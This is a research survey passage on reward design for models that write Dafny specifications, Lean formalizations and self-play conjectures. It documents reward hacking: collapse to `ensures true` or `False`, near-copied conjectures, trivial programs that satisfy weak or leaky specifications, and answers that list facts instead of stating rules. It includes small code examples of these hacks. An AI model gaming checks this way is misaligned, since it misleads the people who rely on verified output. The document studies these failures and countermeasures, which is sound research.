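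The "weak" group also includes specifications that may not be weak. In some cases the comparison with the reference failed to parse, and one printed example may reflect a fault in the reference more than in the model's output. In that example, the program handles weather data, and the generated precondition requires humidity and pressure to be at least zero. Claude's reference requires every value to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius and makes sense for temperatures but not for humidity or pressure. The generated specification fails the comparison because it excludes negative humidity and pressure, which the reference allows.

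### Harder programs and new postconditions

Yan and colleagues built a benchmark, DafnyComp, to test models on less familiar programs. They used Claude to chain together functions from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, so that the output of one became the input of another. A specification for such a program has to account for how the functions work together.

On 300 of these programs, reinforcement learning raised the 14B model's verification rate from 8.3% (25 programs) to 14.0% (42) and its spec superiority rate, the share with strong specifications, from 4.7% (14) to 7.7% (23). Claude, which had written the training references, produced verified output for 2.7% of the programs.

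Strong specifications made up about 55% of the verified ones both before and after reinforcement learning. The additional passes were therefore not mainly weak specifications, unlike those gained when the reward covered verification alone. But the gain was only nine strong specifications, and the comparison is with supervised training, so it does not isolate the effect of the subset reward.

Yan and colleagues also looked for specifications that the supervised model never wrote. They collected all the postconditions from 128 of its attempts at each program and used Dafny to test whether a new postcondition added anything to them. For about 8% of programs, the main model trained with reinforcement learning wrote at least one that did in 128 attempts. One of these postconditions specified the exact result of a method that multiplies each input by either a chosen factor or 4.

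The figure exceeded 17% for a variant trained with the syntax and subset rewards but no verification reward. However, the formula for novelty does not require the postcondition to be valid, so unless the researchers also checked validity, some of the postconditions counted as novel may be false. Some of the printed examples of novelty are loop annotations rather than postconditions. They either help Dafny prove termination or list the variables a loop may change.

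Six small tests with hidden assumptions or bugs gave mixed results. In one, an absolute-value method returned negative inputs unchanged. The model's specification required a result of at least zero, so Dafny rejected the code. Such a rejection helps find bugs, but the same output would have failed the verification reward during training.

Another test contained a faulty method for finding the larger of two numbers. The model's postconditions required the result to be at least as large as each number, which exposed the bug but would also allow 100 as the larger of 3 and 5. In a third test, a method divided 100 by its input. The model correctly excluded zero, but it also required the input to divide 100 exactly, although the method works for any nonzero whole number. The program passed verification, and Yan and colleagues present this precondition as a success.

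### SpecRL's graded reward

Because the subset reward gives no incentive to improve on a weak reference, Huang and colleagues replaced it with a reward that rises with every spectest the specification rejects. An output can earn up to 1.00 in four stages:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The program compiles | 0.15 |
| The program verifies | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects spectests | up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

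An output that fails one stage gets no reward from the later ones, so the spectest stage applies only to verified programs. An output gets zero reward overall if it changes the original code, makes Dafny assume something without proof, or has an explicitly vacuous specification such as `ensures true`.

The experiments started from the supervised Re:Form models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained each on 4,389 of the translated Python programs, with eight outputs per GRPO group. For comparison, they trained another set of models with a superiority reward, their version of the subset reward. The superiority reward kept the first three stages but gave either full or no credit for the fourth, depending on whether the specification implied the reference.

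The main test used 232 DafnyComp programs, with eight attempts at each. The next table gives average results per attempt for three of the sizes.

| Model size | Training | Verified | Spectests rejected | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Supervised only | 1.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.5B | Superiority reward | 2.9% | 17.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.5B | Spectest reward | 3.6% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.5B | Supervised only | 1.7% | 17.8% | 0.1% |
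| 1.5B | Superiority reward | 3.1% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| 1.5B | Spectest reward | 4.4% | 22.2% | 0.6% |
| 7B | Supervised only | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| 7B | Superiority reward | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| 7B | Spectest reward | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

The 3B model's spectest results were in the same order. It rejected 17.1% after supervised training, 17.8% with the superiority reward and 22.7% with the spectest reward. The spectest reward also brought its verification rate to 8.0%.

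At 7B, the spectest reward nearly doubled the verification rate and improved both measures of strength. With eight attempts per program, the model trained on this reward verified 39 of the 232 programs at least once, compared with 33 for the superiority reward and 26 for supervised training. These are large relative gains, but nine out of ten single attempts still failed.

The results on 107 of the longer programs from DafnyBench, an older benchmark, were similar. The 7B model's verification rate rose from 22.4% to 26.4%, and the share of spectests it rejected rose from 13.8% to 16.5%. The superiority reward gave results in between, at 24.8% and 14.7%.

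### What the spectest score includes

The spectest scores seem to include unverified output here too. The 7B model rejected 24.3% of the spectests, but only 10.4% of its output verified. If unverified output had counted as zero, the score could not have exceeded 10.4%. An average over verified output alone could reach 24.3%, but Huang and colleagues' explanation for one of their experiments holds only if unverified specifications can score well.

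The score may also reflect how often the output compiled. In the 7B model, both kinds of reinforcement learning raised the compile rate from 67% to about 78%. If output that did not compile counted as zero, the score for compiling output alone can be found by dividing by these rates. That score would be about 27% for supervised training, 23% for the superiority reward and 31% for the spectest reward. The gain from the spectest reward would be smaller, and the loss from the superiority reward larger, than the unadjusted scores suggest.

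Huang and colleagues attribute the superiority reward's poor result to the fact that it stops rising once a specification implies the reference. This could explain why the spectest score did not improve, but not why it fell. It also does not explain the last column of the table. At 7B, the superiority reward hardly raised the number of specifications at least as strong as the reference, although it directly encouraged them, while the spectest reward doubled that number.

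Re:Form's subset reward had done much better on familiar programs, where it raised the 7B model's spec superiority rate from 27.9% to 49.8%. The difference may come from the harder test programs, the training settings or the simpler version of the check. Huang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and do not report how much results vary between repeated runs, so it does not establish that references are generally a poor basis for a reward.

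### Why stronger specifications might verify more often

Rewarding strength also raised the verification rate, which is surprising because a longer or stricter specification should in theory be more likely to fail. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that Dafny checks a method call using only the called method's specification, so strengthening that specification can let the callers verify. For example, a caller may need the result of Max to be an element of the array, which Dafny can confirm only if Max's specification guarantees it.

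This effect has many chances to occur in the DafnyComp programs, which contain 5.7 methods on average. The DafnyBench programs contain 3.0, so the benefit should be smaller there if this explanation is correct. The verification rate did rise much less on DafnyBench in relative terms, by 18% compared with 91% on DafnyComp. But the absolute gains were similar, at 4 and 5 percentage points, so this comparison supports the explanation only weakly.

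The spectests also cover just one method in each program, so they do not directly reward strong specifications for the methods it calls. The explanation holds only if the model either applies what it learned about the tested method to the others or discovers that stronger specifications help the whole program pass the verification stage. Comparing programs with and without internal calls would test the explanation more directly.

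### Removing one part of the reward

Huang and colleagues also trained two versions of the 1.5B model, each without one stage of the reward. Without the spectest stage, the model rejected 19.1% of the spectests, compared with 22.2% with the full reward, and its verification rate was also lower. The 19.1% was still higher than the 17.8% from supervised training. As in Re:Form's final results, training for validity without a reward for strength did not lower the overall measure of strength below its starting point.

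The experiment removed only the spectest stage, so the zero reward for vacuous output presumably remained and may have prevented a worse decline. The gain over supervised training could also come from a higher compile rate. If about 78% of this version's output compiled, as in the other 1.5B runs with reinforcement learning, the output that compiled rejected about 24.5% of the spectests, compared with about 27% for the supervised model.

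Without the verification stage, the model rejected 29.4% of the spectests, the highest score in the comparison, but its verification rate fell below the supervised model's 1.7%. Under this reward, a specification can score higher by ruling out results that the program does produce. At the extreme, `ensures false` rejects every spectest and would earn the maximum of 0.70. The 29.4% score suggests that the model did not write such specifications every time, since the score would then have been much higher.

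Re:Form's variant without a verification reward did not have this problem. Its verification rate was lower than the main model's but higher than after supervised training. This may be because the check for the subset reward inserts the comparison into the program and runs Dafny on the result. An invalid specification could make that run fail, so the subset reward may have partly rewarded verification as well.

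### Why vacuous output earns nothing

The penalty for vacuous specifications is easier to understand from the reward's weights. Without it, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for a program that compiles and verifies, even though it rejects no spectests. A full specification earns 1.00 if it verifies and 0.20 if it compiles but fails. If it always compiles and verifies with probability p, its expected reward is

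0.20(1 − p) + 1.00p = 0.20 + 0.80p.

This exceeds 0.50 only if p is greater than 37.5%. The calculation is not in the paper, but Huang and colleagues justify the penalty on the same grounds, that a vacuous specification that passes can score higher than a meaningful one that fails. They add that once a model has learned to prefer vacuous output, it might need many updates to find informative specifications again.

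On DafnyComp, the 7B model's output verified only 10.4% of the time even after training. If full specifications had the same chance of verifying, their expected reward would be 0.28, below the 0.50 for `ensures true`. But training used easier programs. On programs like those, Yan and colleagues found that 53.3% of the supervised 7B model's output verified, but only 27.9% was at least as strong as the reference. The supervised 0.5B model's output verified 33.6% of the time, including weak specifications. The incentive to write vacuous output would therefore have been strongest for small models and difficult programs.

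With the penalty, an explicitly vacuous specification earns less than an informative one that fails. If a GRPO group contains one vacuous specification and three informative ones that compile but fail, the rewards are 0, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The vacuous one gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each. A designer would want these signs, which a reward for verification alone would reverse.

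Specifications that are weak but not vacuous still have an advantage under the penalty. The next table applies the weights to the three specifications of Max from the earlier spectest example, with `ensures true` for comparison. The last column shows how often the full specification would have to verify to match each of the others, assuming the weaker ones always verify.

| Specification of Max | Spectests rejected | Reward if it verifies | Pass rate the full specification needs |
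|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true`, without the penalty | 0/4 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| Non-empty array; result at least every element | 1/4 | 0.625 | 53% |
| Result also an element, but nothing about empty arrays | 3/4 | 0.875 | 84% |
| Full specification | 4/4 | 1.00 | – |

The second row has a higher threshold than the first, so a model that rarely gets a full specification verified would still earn more reward by writing a weak one. The spectest reward raised both measures of strength despite this incentive. Weak specifications do not always verify, and GRPO can improve specifications one clause at a time when outputs in the same group differ. But a trivial clause such as "the length is at least zero" might pass a filter for vacuous output and would then earn the full 0.50.

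### How much the two projects can establish

SpecRL uses the same translated programs and supervised models as Re:Form, along with references written by Claude, so it is not an independent replication. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1 generated the spectests. Because one procedure produced the spectests for both training and testing, a model could learn to exclude the kinds of error that procedure tends to generate. This is less likely to explain the whole gain because the 7B model also had a higher spec superiority rate, a measure that does not use spectests.

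The strength reward took a manageable amount of compute. Scoring the outputs took 47.8% of each training step, but running the verifier took more of the Dafny time than running the spectests. The four SpecRL training runs took about 3,160 GPU-hours in total.

All the trained models had at most 14 billion parameters and worked only in Dafny, and those in Re:Form wrote specifications without reasoning first. Larger models that reason before answering may get full specifications verified more often, which would weaken the incentive to leave clauses out. GPT-5.1, without this training, verified 22.8% of the DafnyComp programs at least once in eight attempts, while the 7B SpecRL model verified 16.8%. GPT-5.1's best-of-eight spectest score was slightly lower, at 26.3% compared with 27.0%. Huang and colleagues caution that general-purpose models may have seen related code in training, since all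 three datasets are public.

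## Training experiments in which the model writes mathematical statements

A specification that passes Dafny must at least be true of the program it describes. A translation into Lean can compile without matching its source text, because the compiler doesn't compare the two. A model that invents conjectures for a prover to practise on has no source text to match. Researchers have trained models for both translation and conjecturing with rewards that add to the basic check.

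### What a compiler check alone rewards

A faithful translation of a theorem from complex analysis needs the right library names for open sets and differentiable functions, and one wrong name stops it from compiling. A shorter statement has fewer places for an error, whether or not it is related to the theorem. The statements least likely to fail are `True` and `False`. `False` has no proof, but it still compiles when `sorry` is used in place of one.

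Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this reward directly in *FormaRL*. Their full method gives a reward of 1 if a statement compiles and a model judge, DeepSeek-V3, rates it consistent with the source, and 0 otherwise. They also trained one model without the judge and another without the compiler. The next table shows the results on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

| Reward | Compiles | Judged consistent | Both | Typical output |
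|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% | 0% | a theorem that states only `False` |
| Judge only | 0.3% | 74.7% | 0% | text from the problem, in ordinary language |
| Both | 35.6% | 57.1% | 26.2% | a Lean theorem with hypotheses and a conclusion |

One problem is to prove that a holomorphic function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model trained without the judge named its theorem `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, which refers to the real part instead of the imaginary part, and wrote `False` as the statement. According to Huang, Jin and colleagues, this model soon learned to write the same simple statement for every problem.

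The collapse is far more complete than in Re:Form, where training for verification alone left the number of strong specifications roughly unchanged. One likely reason is that the Lean statement does not have to match a program. FormaRL also omits the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which may have made the collapse easier. The experiment used one small model, and its training data included ProofNet.

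Even the example printed for the full reward is unfaithful. Its hypothesis about the imaginary part is that if f(z) = f(w), then f(z) and f(w) have equal imaginary parts, which is true of every function. Another hypothesis implies that every set of complex numbers is open. This is false, so the theorem holds only because its hypotheses contradict each other.

### FormaRL's results

The training set contained 859 problems from ProofNet and miniF2F, without their Lean versions. A better test is uproof, a collection of problems from 14 undergraduate textbooks, because none of its problems were in the training data. The next table gives single-attempt results on 1,000 uproof problems. The last column shows the share of compiling statements that the judge called faithful.

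| Model | Training | Compiles | Compiles and judged faithful | Faithful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | none, examples in the prompt | 3.7% | 2.4% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | supervised, 25,200 pairs | 20.4% | 7.5% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | FormaRL | 18.6% | 9.6% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | supervised, 25,200 pairs | 21.2% | 7.8% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | FormaRL, after 1,000 pairs | 14.4% | 8.6% | 60% |
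| RAutoformalizer | as published | 14.1% | 6.2% | 44% |
| RAutoformalizer | FormaRL | 20.1% | 11.9% | 59% |

For both 7B models, supervised training on many more examples produced more statements that compiled but fewer that also satisfied the judge. DeepSeek-Math needed some supervised training first because only 0.1% of its output before this training passed both checks, too little for GRPO to reinforce.

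### What a judge's errors cost

Adding a judge lets the reward take meaning into account, but the judge's mistakes also affect the reward. Huang, Jin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 accepted 76.8% of ProofNet's reference translations and rejected 93.5% of statements that a language model had deliberately corrupted.

These error rates matter most when the model being trained is weak. Suppose only 10 of 100 compiling statements are faithful. The judge accepts about 8 of the faithful statements and 6 of the 90 unfaithful ones, so more than 40% of the rewards go to unfaithful statements. If 50 of the 100 were faithful, only about 8% of the rewards would go to unfaithful ones.

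Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to produce a wrong statement that the judge accepts. A weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rejected 79.7% of the corrupted ProofNet statements. If its errors are independent, it would reject eight wrong statements in a row only about 16% of the time (0.797⁸).

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Coder with this weaker judge. On uproof, more of its statements compiled than with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge (28.5% against 18.6%), but fewer of the compiled statements were faithful (41% against 52%). Overall, 11.7% of its attempts passed both checks, against 9.6% with DeepSeek-V3. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also scored the test, so this model was trained and tested with the same judge. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with DeepSeek-V3 did better, at 33.6% against 31.3%.

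To check for exploitation of the judge, Huang, Jin and colleagues reviewed 100 samples from each of two models by hand. Among statements that compiled, human reviewers accepted 38.8% of those from the FormaRL-trained model, and the test judge accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer without FormaRL, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points above the human rate for both models, so training did not seem to widen the gap. This supports the claim that FormaRL improved faithfulness, although the samples were small and came from two different models rather than from one model before and after training.

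### ReForm's reward for self-criticism

In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to check their own translations. Within one output, the model drafts a Lean statement, writes a critique of whether it matches the source, and revises the statement until it finds no errors.

The final statement receives a reward of 1 only if it compiles and the judge model, CriticLean-14B, rates it consistent with the source. Each critique also receives a reward of 1 if a second judge model, Qwen3-235B, rates it accurate. Without this second reward, a model could learn to approve its first draft with an empty critique.

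Rewarding critiques gives the model an incentive to write more of them. ReForm assigns each step its own reward plus a discounted sum of later rewards, and caps the total at the largest possible single reward. If there is no discount and three accurate critiques precede a correct final statement, the first step's total would be 4 without the cap, and more if the model added further critiques. The cap reduces it to 1, the same as every other step.

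The next table shows how often the 8B model's statements compiled and satisfied Qwen3-235B.

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% | 46.7% |
| No reward for critiques | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% |
| No cap | 84.0% | 59.6% | 48.9% | 26.7% |
| No reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| One draft, no critiques | 82.7% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 16.7% |

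Reinforcement learning with both rewards raised the score by 2.5 to 7.9 percentage points on the three larger benchmarks. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the score rose from 30.0% to 46.7%, or five more problems. The reward for critiques made no difference on miniF2F or ProofNet but added 5.2 points on PutnamBench, whose problems are harder and come from college-level competitions. The model trained without the cap did worse than the model with no reinforcement learning.

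None of these versions was trained on compilation alone, so the table can't show how much the judge contributed. Both judges also supplied rewards during training, so neither was independent of it. Chen and colleagues describe CriticLean-14B as an independent check on the results, but it supplied the reward for final statements. Qwen3-235B, which produced the scores in the table, supplied the reward for critiques.

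Human review gives better evidence about the final 8B model. Reviewers judged 86.1% of its miniF2F statements and 69.4% of its ProofNet statements correct, close to the automatic scores of 87.7% and 65.6%. They reviewed only the final model, so their judgments confirm its performance but not the gain from reinforcement learning.

### StepFun-Formalizer's reference check

*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge with a strict version of BEq, which tests whether a statement and its reference imply each other. This version uses only the library search, with no proofs written by a language model, and has a limit of 60 seconds. A statement earns 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise.

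This reward blocks the two safest outputs, `False` and `True`. Anything follows from `False`, but `False` does not follow from a true reference. `True` follows from any reference, but deriving the reference from `True` would mean proving the theorem, and BEq also requires the proof to use the statement it starts from.

The starting models, the 7B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, first had supervised training on about 183,000 translated problems and 5,800 worked examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then reused the problems from those 5,800 examples. Over 450 steps, the 7B model's average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347, and its single-attempt score across three benchmarks rose from 25.8% to 30.3%. The next table shows the final scores alongside those of Kimina-Autoformalizer, which translated the 183,000 problems.

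| Model | FormalMATH-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer 7B | 35.1% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
| StepFun-Formalizer 7B | 38.3% | 25.1% | 5.2% |
| StepFun-Formalizer 32B | 40.5% | 26.7% | 6.9% |

The main ablations changed the supervised data, not the reward. Removing the reasoning examples lowered the 7B model's ProverBench score from 25.1% to 21.8%, and its score with 16 attempts from 37.9% to 25.3%. The same kind of BEq check served as both reward and test, so the scores could include some statements that BEq wrongly accepts. BEq more often makes the opposite error, rejecting faithful statements, so many good translations receive no reward.

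Reference statements can also be wrong. Experts who reviewed existing Lean statements for Chen and colleagues found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. When the reference is wrong, a reference-based reward gives nothing for a correct translation. StepFun-Formalizer's training data included both collections, though most of its problems came from another source. The same errors affect the test of FormaRL's judge, since some of the ProofNet references that DeepSeek-V3 rejected may have been wrong.

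Wu and colleagues also measured how many translated statements a separate prover could prove. Out of 10,000 problems, it proved 4,940 of StepFun-Formalizer's statements and 4,549 of Kimina's. They present this as a sign of usefulness, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness because dropping a difficult part of a problem makes the statement easier to prove.

### Conjectures for a prover to practise on

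A prover learns little from a theorem if every attempt to prove it fails. One solution is self-play, in which a conjecturer writes new theorems and the prover tries to prove them. If the conjecturer earned a reward for every provable theorem, it could write 1 + 1 = 2 each time. *Flood and Harvest* explains that the proof checker cannot prevent this.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, trained one model to play both roles. The conjecturer receives a theorem with its proof, along with a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related theorem. The prover then makes several attempts at it. A conjecture becomes training data for the conjecturer only if it meets three conditions:

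- **Difficulty:** at least one attempt succeeds, but no more than a quarter do.
- **Relevance:** the successful proof uses the lemma.
- **Elegance:** the conjecture passes a filter for overly clumsy statements.

The upper limit on the success rate excludes trivial statements such as 1 + 1 = 2. Dong and Ma also removed some inputs whose lemma appeared too often, to keep the conjecturer from concentrating on a few proof techniques. Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists unstable training and a tendency to concentrate on particular topics among STP's weaknesses.

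STP proved 28.5% of the theorems in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of competition-level problems. The previous best was about 13%, from expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a prover on its own successful proofs. Generated conjectures may help by giving the prover more correct proofs to train on. At one point in a run using the proof language Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempted proofs of the remaining unproved theorems were correct, while the prover could prove at least 47% of the conjectures.

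### Drift towards contrived theorems

A theorem can also be hard to prove because it is badly written. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how far a conjecturer drifts toward writing such theorems over a long run. They used separate copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as conjecturer and solver, with 3,323 Lean theorems as targets. For each unsolved target, the conjecturer wrote a simpler related theorem, and the solver made eight attempts.

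The difficulty reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that it is 0 if every attempt fails or if s is among the top 30% in the batch. In the full method, a third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores how relevant the conjecture is to its target and how clearly it is written. The conjecturer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score.

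Without the Guide, over 80% of conjectures eventually had a conclusion of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' levels.

The form "A or B" may suit this reward because it is true if either part is. A conjecturer can add false alternatives to a simple fact. The resulting statement is less informative than the fact alone, but the solver has to find the part it can prove, and the solver may fail often enough for the conjecture to count as difficult. Bailey and colleagues did not test this explanation.

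The large drift reduced the solver's performance only modestly. The researchers fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of target theorems the solver would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 percentage points. The run without the Guide also did better than one with an untrained conjecturer, whose theorems soon became too easy. Training on difficulty alone was therefore still useful, even though it produced contrived theorems.

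Relevance seems to have mattered more. In another run, the conjecturer worked without the Guide or a target theorem. It produced many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but the solver did no better on the targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The Guide relies on human judgement about what counts as contrived. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they looked for flaws in the generated theorems and told the Guide to penalize them. The Guide does not learn during training, so a conjecturer might eventually produce theorems with flaws that the instructions do not cover.

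### Copying as a route to relevance

*CompassPlay* (2026) tests a different measure of usefulness. Training the solver on a proof changes its parameters in a direction called the gradient. The method gives a conjecture a high reward if its proofs would change the solver in nearly the same direction as the proof of a known theorem. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide.

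In the Lean experiments, the conjecturer could see the known theorem, so copying it was an easy way to earn a high reward. A difficulty filter limited eligibility to conjectures that the solver proved in some but not all attempts. Even so, by iteration 75, 96% of eligible conjectures were near-copies (token similarity to the original above 0.8), and many differed only in their names. With a reward for difficulty alone, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by iteration 40.

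To discourage copying, the revised reward multiplies the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and J = 0.9 then scores 0.095, while a less similar theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and J = 0.4 scores 0.30. This change suppressed the copying, and the revised method solved as many target theorems as 150 iterations of the difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each result comes from a single run. Token overlap is only a rough measure of novelty, because renaming variables lowers it without changing the theorem.

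### How the designs compare

| Design | Examples | What can still earn a reward | Comparison with validity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | FormaRL, ReForm | wrong statements that the judge accepts | FormaRL only |
| Equivalence to a reference | StepFun-Formalizer | statements that repeat the reference's errors | none in the main ablations |
| Difficulty band with a test of relevance or quality | STP, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, *CompassPlay* | contrived theorems or disguised copies | other baselines |

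Comparing the model's statement with a reference is the strictest check of meaning, but somebody has to write a correct reference for each problem. Using a judge requires only the source text, so FormaRL could train on 859 problems without formal translations. Neither check suits conjectures directly, since a new conjecture has no source or reference to match. Rewarding conjectures when the prover's success rate falls within a set range requires only that rate, but the rate depends on the prover's current ability and does not measure mathematical interest.

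Only FormaRL directly shows what happens when validity is the whole reward. The main results for STP compare it with expert iteration, which has no conjecturer. The two later self-play projects compare their rewards with a reward for difficulty alone, which already excludes the easiest theorems. A useful next experiment would train the supervised ReForm or StepFun-Formalizer model with compilation as the only reward. Both are much better at Lean than FormaRL's starting model was, so the result would help show whether the collapse to `False` came from the reward alone or partly from a weak starting model.

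## Training experiments in which the model works to a fixed check

A model that writes a program for a supplied specification cannot raise its reward by weakening the specification. But if the specification requires very little, a one-line program that does nothing useful earns the same reward as a real solution.

### Programs written to supplied Dafny specifications

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny programs. The tasks came from an existing Dafny translation of APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each prompt contained a description in ordinary language, a formal specification, sometimes helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 prompts for training and 265 for validation.

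The reward had three levels:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Compiles and verifies | 1.0 |
| Compiles but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Does not compile, or tampers with the check | 0 |

The system checked for tampering by comparing the preconditions and postconditions in the output with the originals. It also searched for commands that switch off verification or make Dafny assume something false.

The mean validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the training reward had reached 0.752, which Tan takes as a sign of overfitting.

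These figures are mean rewards, not pass rates, because programs that compile but don't verify also receive some reward. A mean reward of 0.581 is consistent with any pass rate from 53%, if all the other programs compiled, to 58%, if none did. The starting model's 0.022 could mean that 2.2% of its programs verified, or that none verified and 22% compiled. Either way, the model got much better at writing programs that Dafny verifies.

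### A weak specification and a leaked answer

To find out what the model had learned, Tan read its outputs for five validation prompts, which the training system had logged at every checkpoint. The programs had become short and hardly changed between checkpoints. Two of the tasks show how such programs could earn the full reward.

In the task Cowbell Packing, the specification requires only that the result not be negative. With some names changed, this is a program that verifies:

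```dafny
method CowbellPacking(x: int, y: int, items: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidInput(x, y, items)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny's verdict is correct, and the tampering check finds nothing because the model did not change the specification. The ladder method described by Silva and colleagues has the same fault, but here training rewarded the model for exploiting it.

The task Farm-area, again with some names changed, has a different fault:

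```dafny
function AreaLeft(x: int, y: int): int
  requires ValidFarm(x, y)
{
  x * y - x - y + 1
}

method FarmArea(x: int, y: int) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidFarm(x, y)
  ensures r == AreaLeft(x, y)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := AreaLeft(x, y);
}
```

This specification is strong because it allows exactly one result for each valid input. But the helper function that defines the result also computes it, so the model only has to call that function. Tan calls this specification leakage. In other tasks, a true-or-false helper function reveals the answer, and the program only has to test it.

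The Cowbell Packing program is useless, but the Farm-area program returns the right answer (12 for a farm of 5 by 4), so a user who only wanted working code could accept it. Rewarding it harms training, because the model learns to look for a helper function instead of working out an algorithm. Measures of strength would not detect this problem. A specification can avoid it by describing the result without giving a way to compute it, as the full specification of Max does.

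Tan also found that the model drifted towards standard templates that compile but do not verify, which fits the partial reward of 0.1.

Five prompts are enough to show that these faults existed and that the model exploited them, but not how much of the rise to 0.581 came from exploitation, because Tan did not classify the outputs for the whole validation set.

### Filtering the training tasks

Tan next removed the faulty tasks, starting this time from the full set of 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark that had supplied the APPS translations. Claude Opus 4.5 gave each task separate scores from 0 to 3 for how faithful the specification was to the description, how much of the answer it leaked, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. The maximum leakage score was apparently 1, although the printed formula lists faithfulness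 twice and omits leakage.

The filter kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. It kept only 29% of the APPS tasks (196 of 677), compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. This suggests that faults were common in the data for the original run, but it is only a rough guide because the filter also removed tasks for being too easy and the scores are one model's judgement.

Rewards were much lower on the filtered tasks:

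| Training tasks | Before training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, unfiltered | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

Tan interprets the lower figures as a more accurate measure of the model's ability, which is plausible. But the gap between the two runs does not measure how much exploitation the filter removed, because the filtered tasks were also harder, came from more sources, and required answers in a new format. The late drop from 0.247 to 0.097 is a separate problem, and it was not simply overfitting, because the training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090.

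Filtering also gave the model less to learn from, because a GRPO group gives no signal if all its outputs fail. If each of K outputs passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Tan used groups of eight outputs. At a pass rate of 2%, about 15% of groups would contain both passing and failing outputs, and at 0.3%, only about 2% would. The partial reward for compiling adds some signal, but only about whether an output compiles. Removing the weak and leaky tasks made the reward more accurate but much rarer, because those tasks had made it easy to earn.

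### The comparison in the thesis's abstract

According to the abstract, training with several attempts per task raised the pass rate on the filtered tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two figures come from different models and measure different things.

The 9.7% is the final mean reward of the 7B model, which had one attempt at each task. The share of its programs that verified may have been lower, because compiling earned partial reward. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved after training, with up to four attempts at each task and Dafny's error messages after each failure. Before training, it solved 5.4% under the same conditions. Tan says the comparison between the two systems is not controlled.

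The extra attempts contributed little, since 87 of the 90 successful validation runs succeeded at the first attempt. In 293 of the 558 training runs where the first attempt failed, the model's later answers shrank to empty or nearly empty edits. In one printed example, an empty method body still compiled, and compiling is worth 0.1 under the reward.

### Lists in place of rules

A check on a finite set of examples leaves a different gap. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of several eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that distinguishes the two. The usual check confirms that the answer gives every listed train the right direction.

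Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. In the logic language Prolog, a good answer is

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

This means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. The answer `eastbound(train0).` also passes, but it only repeats a fact from the prompt. It doesn't explain why train0 goes east or help predict the direction of a new train.

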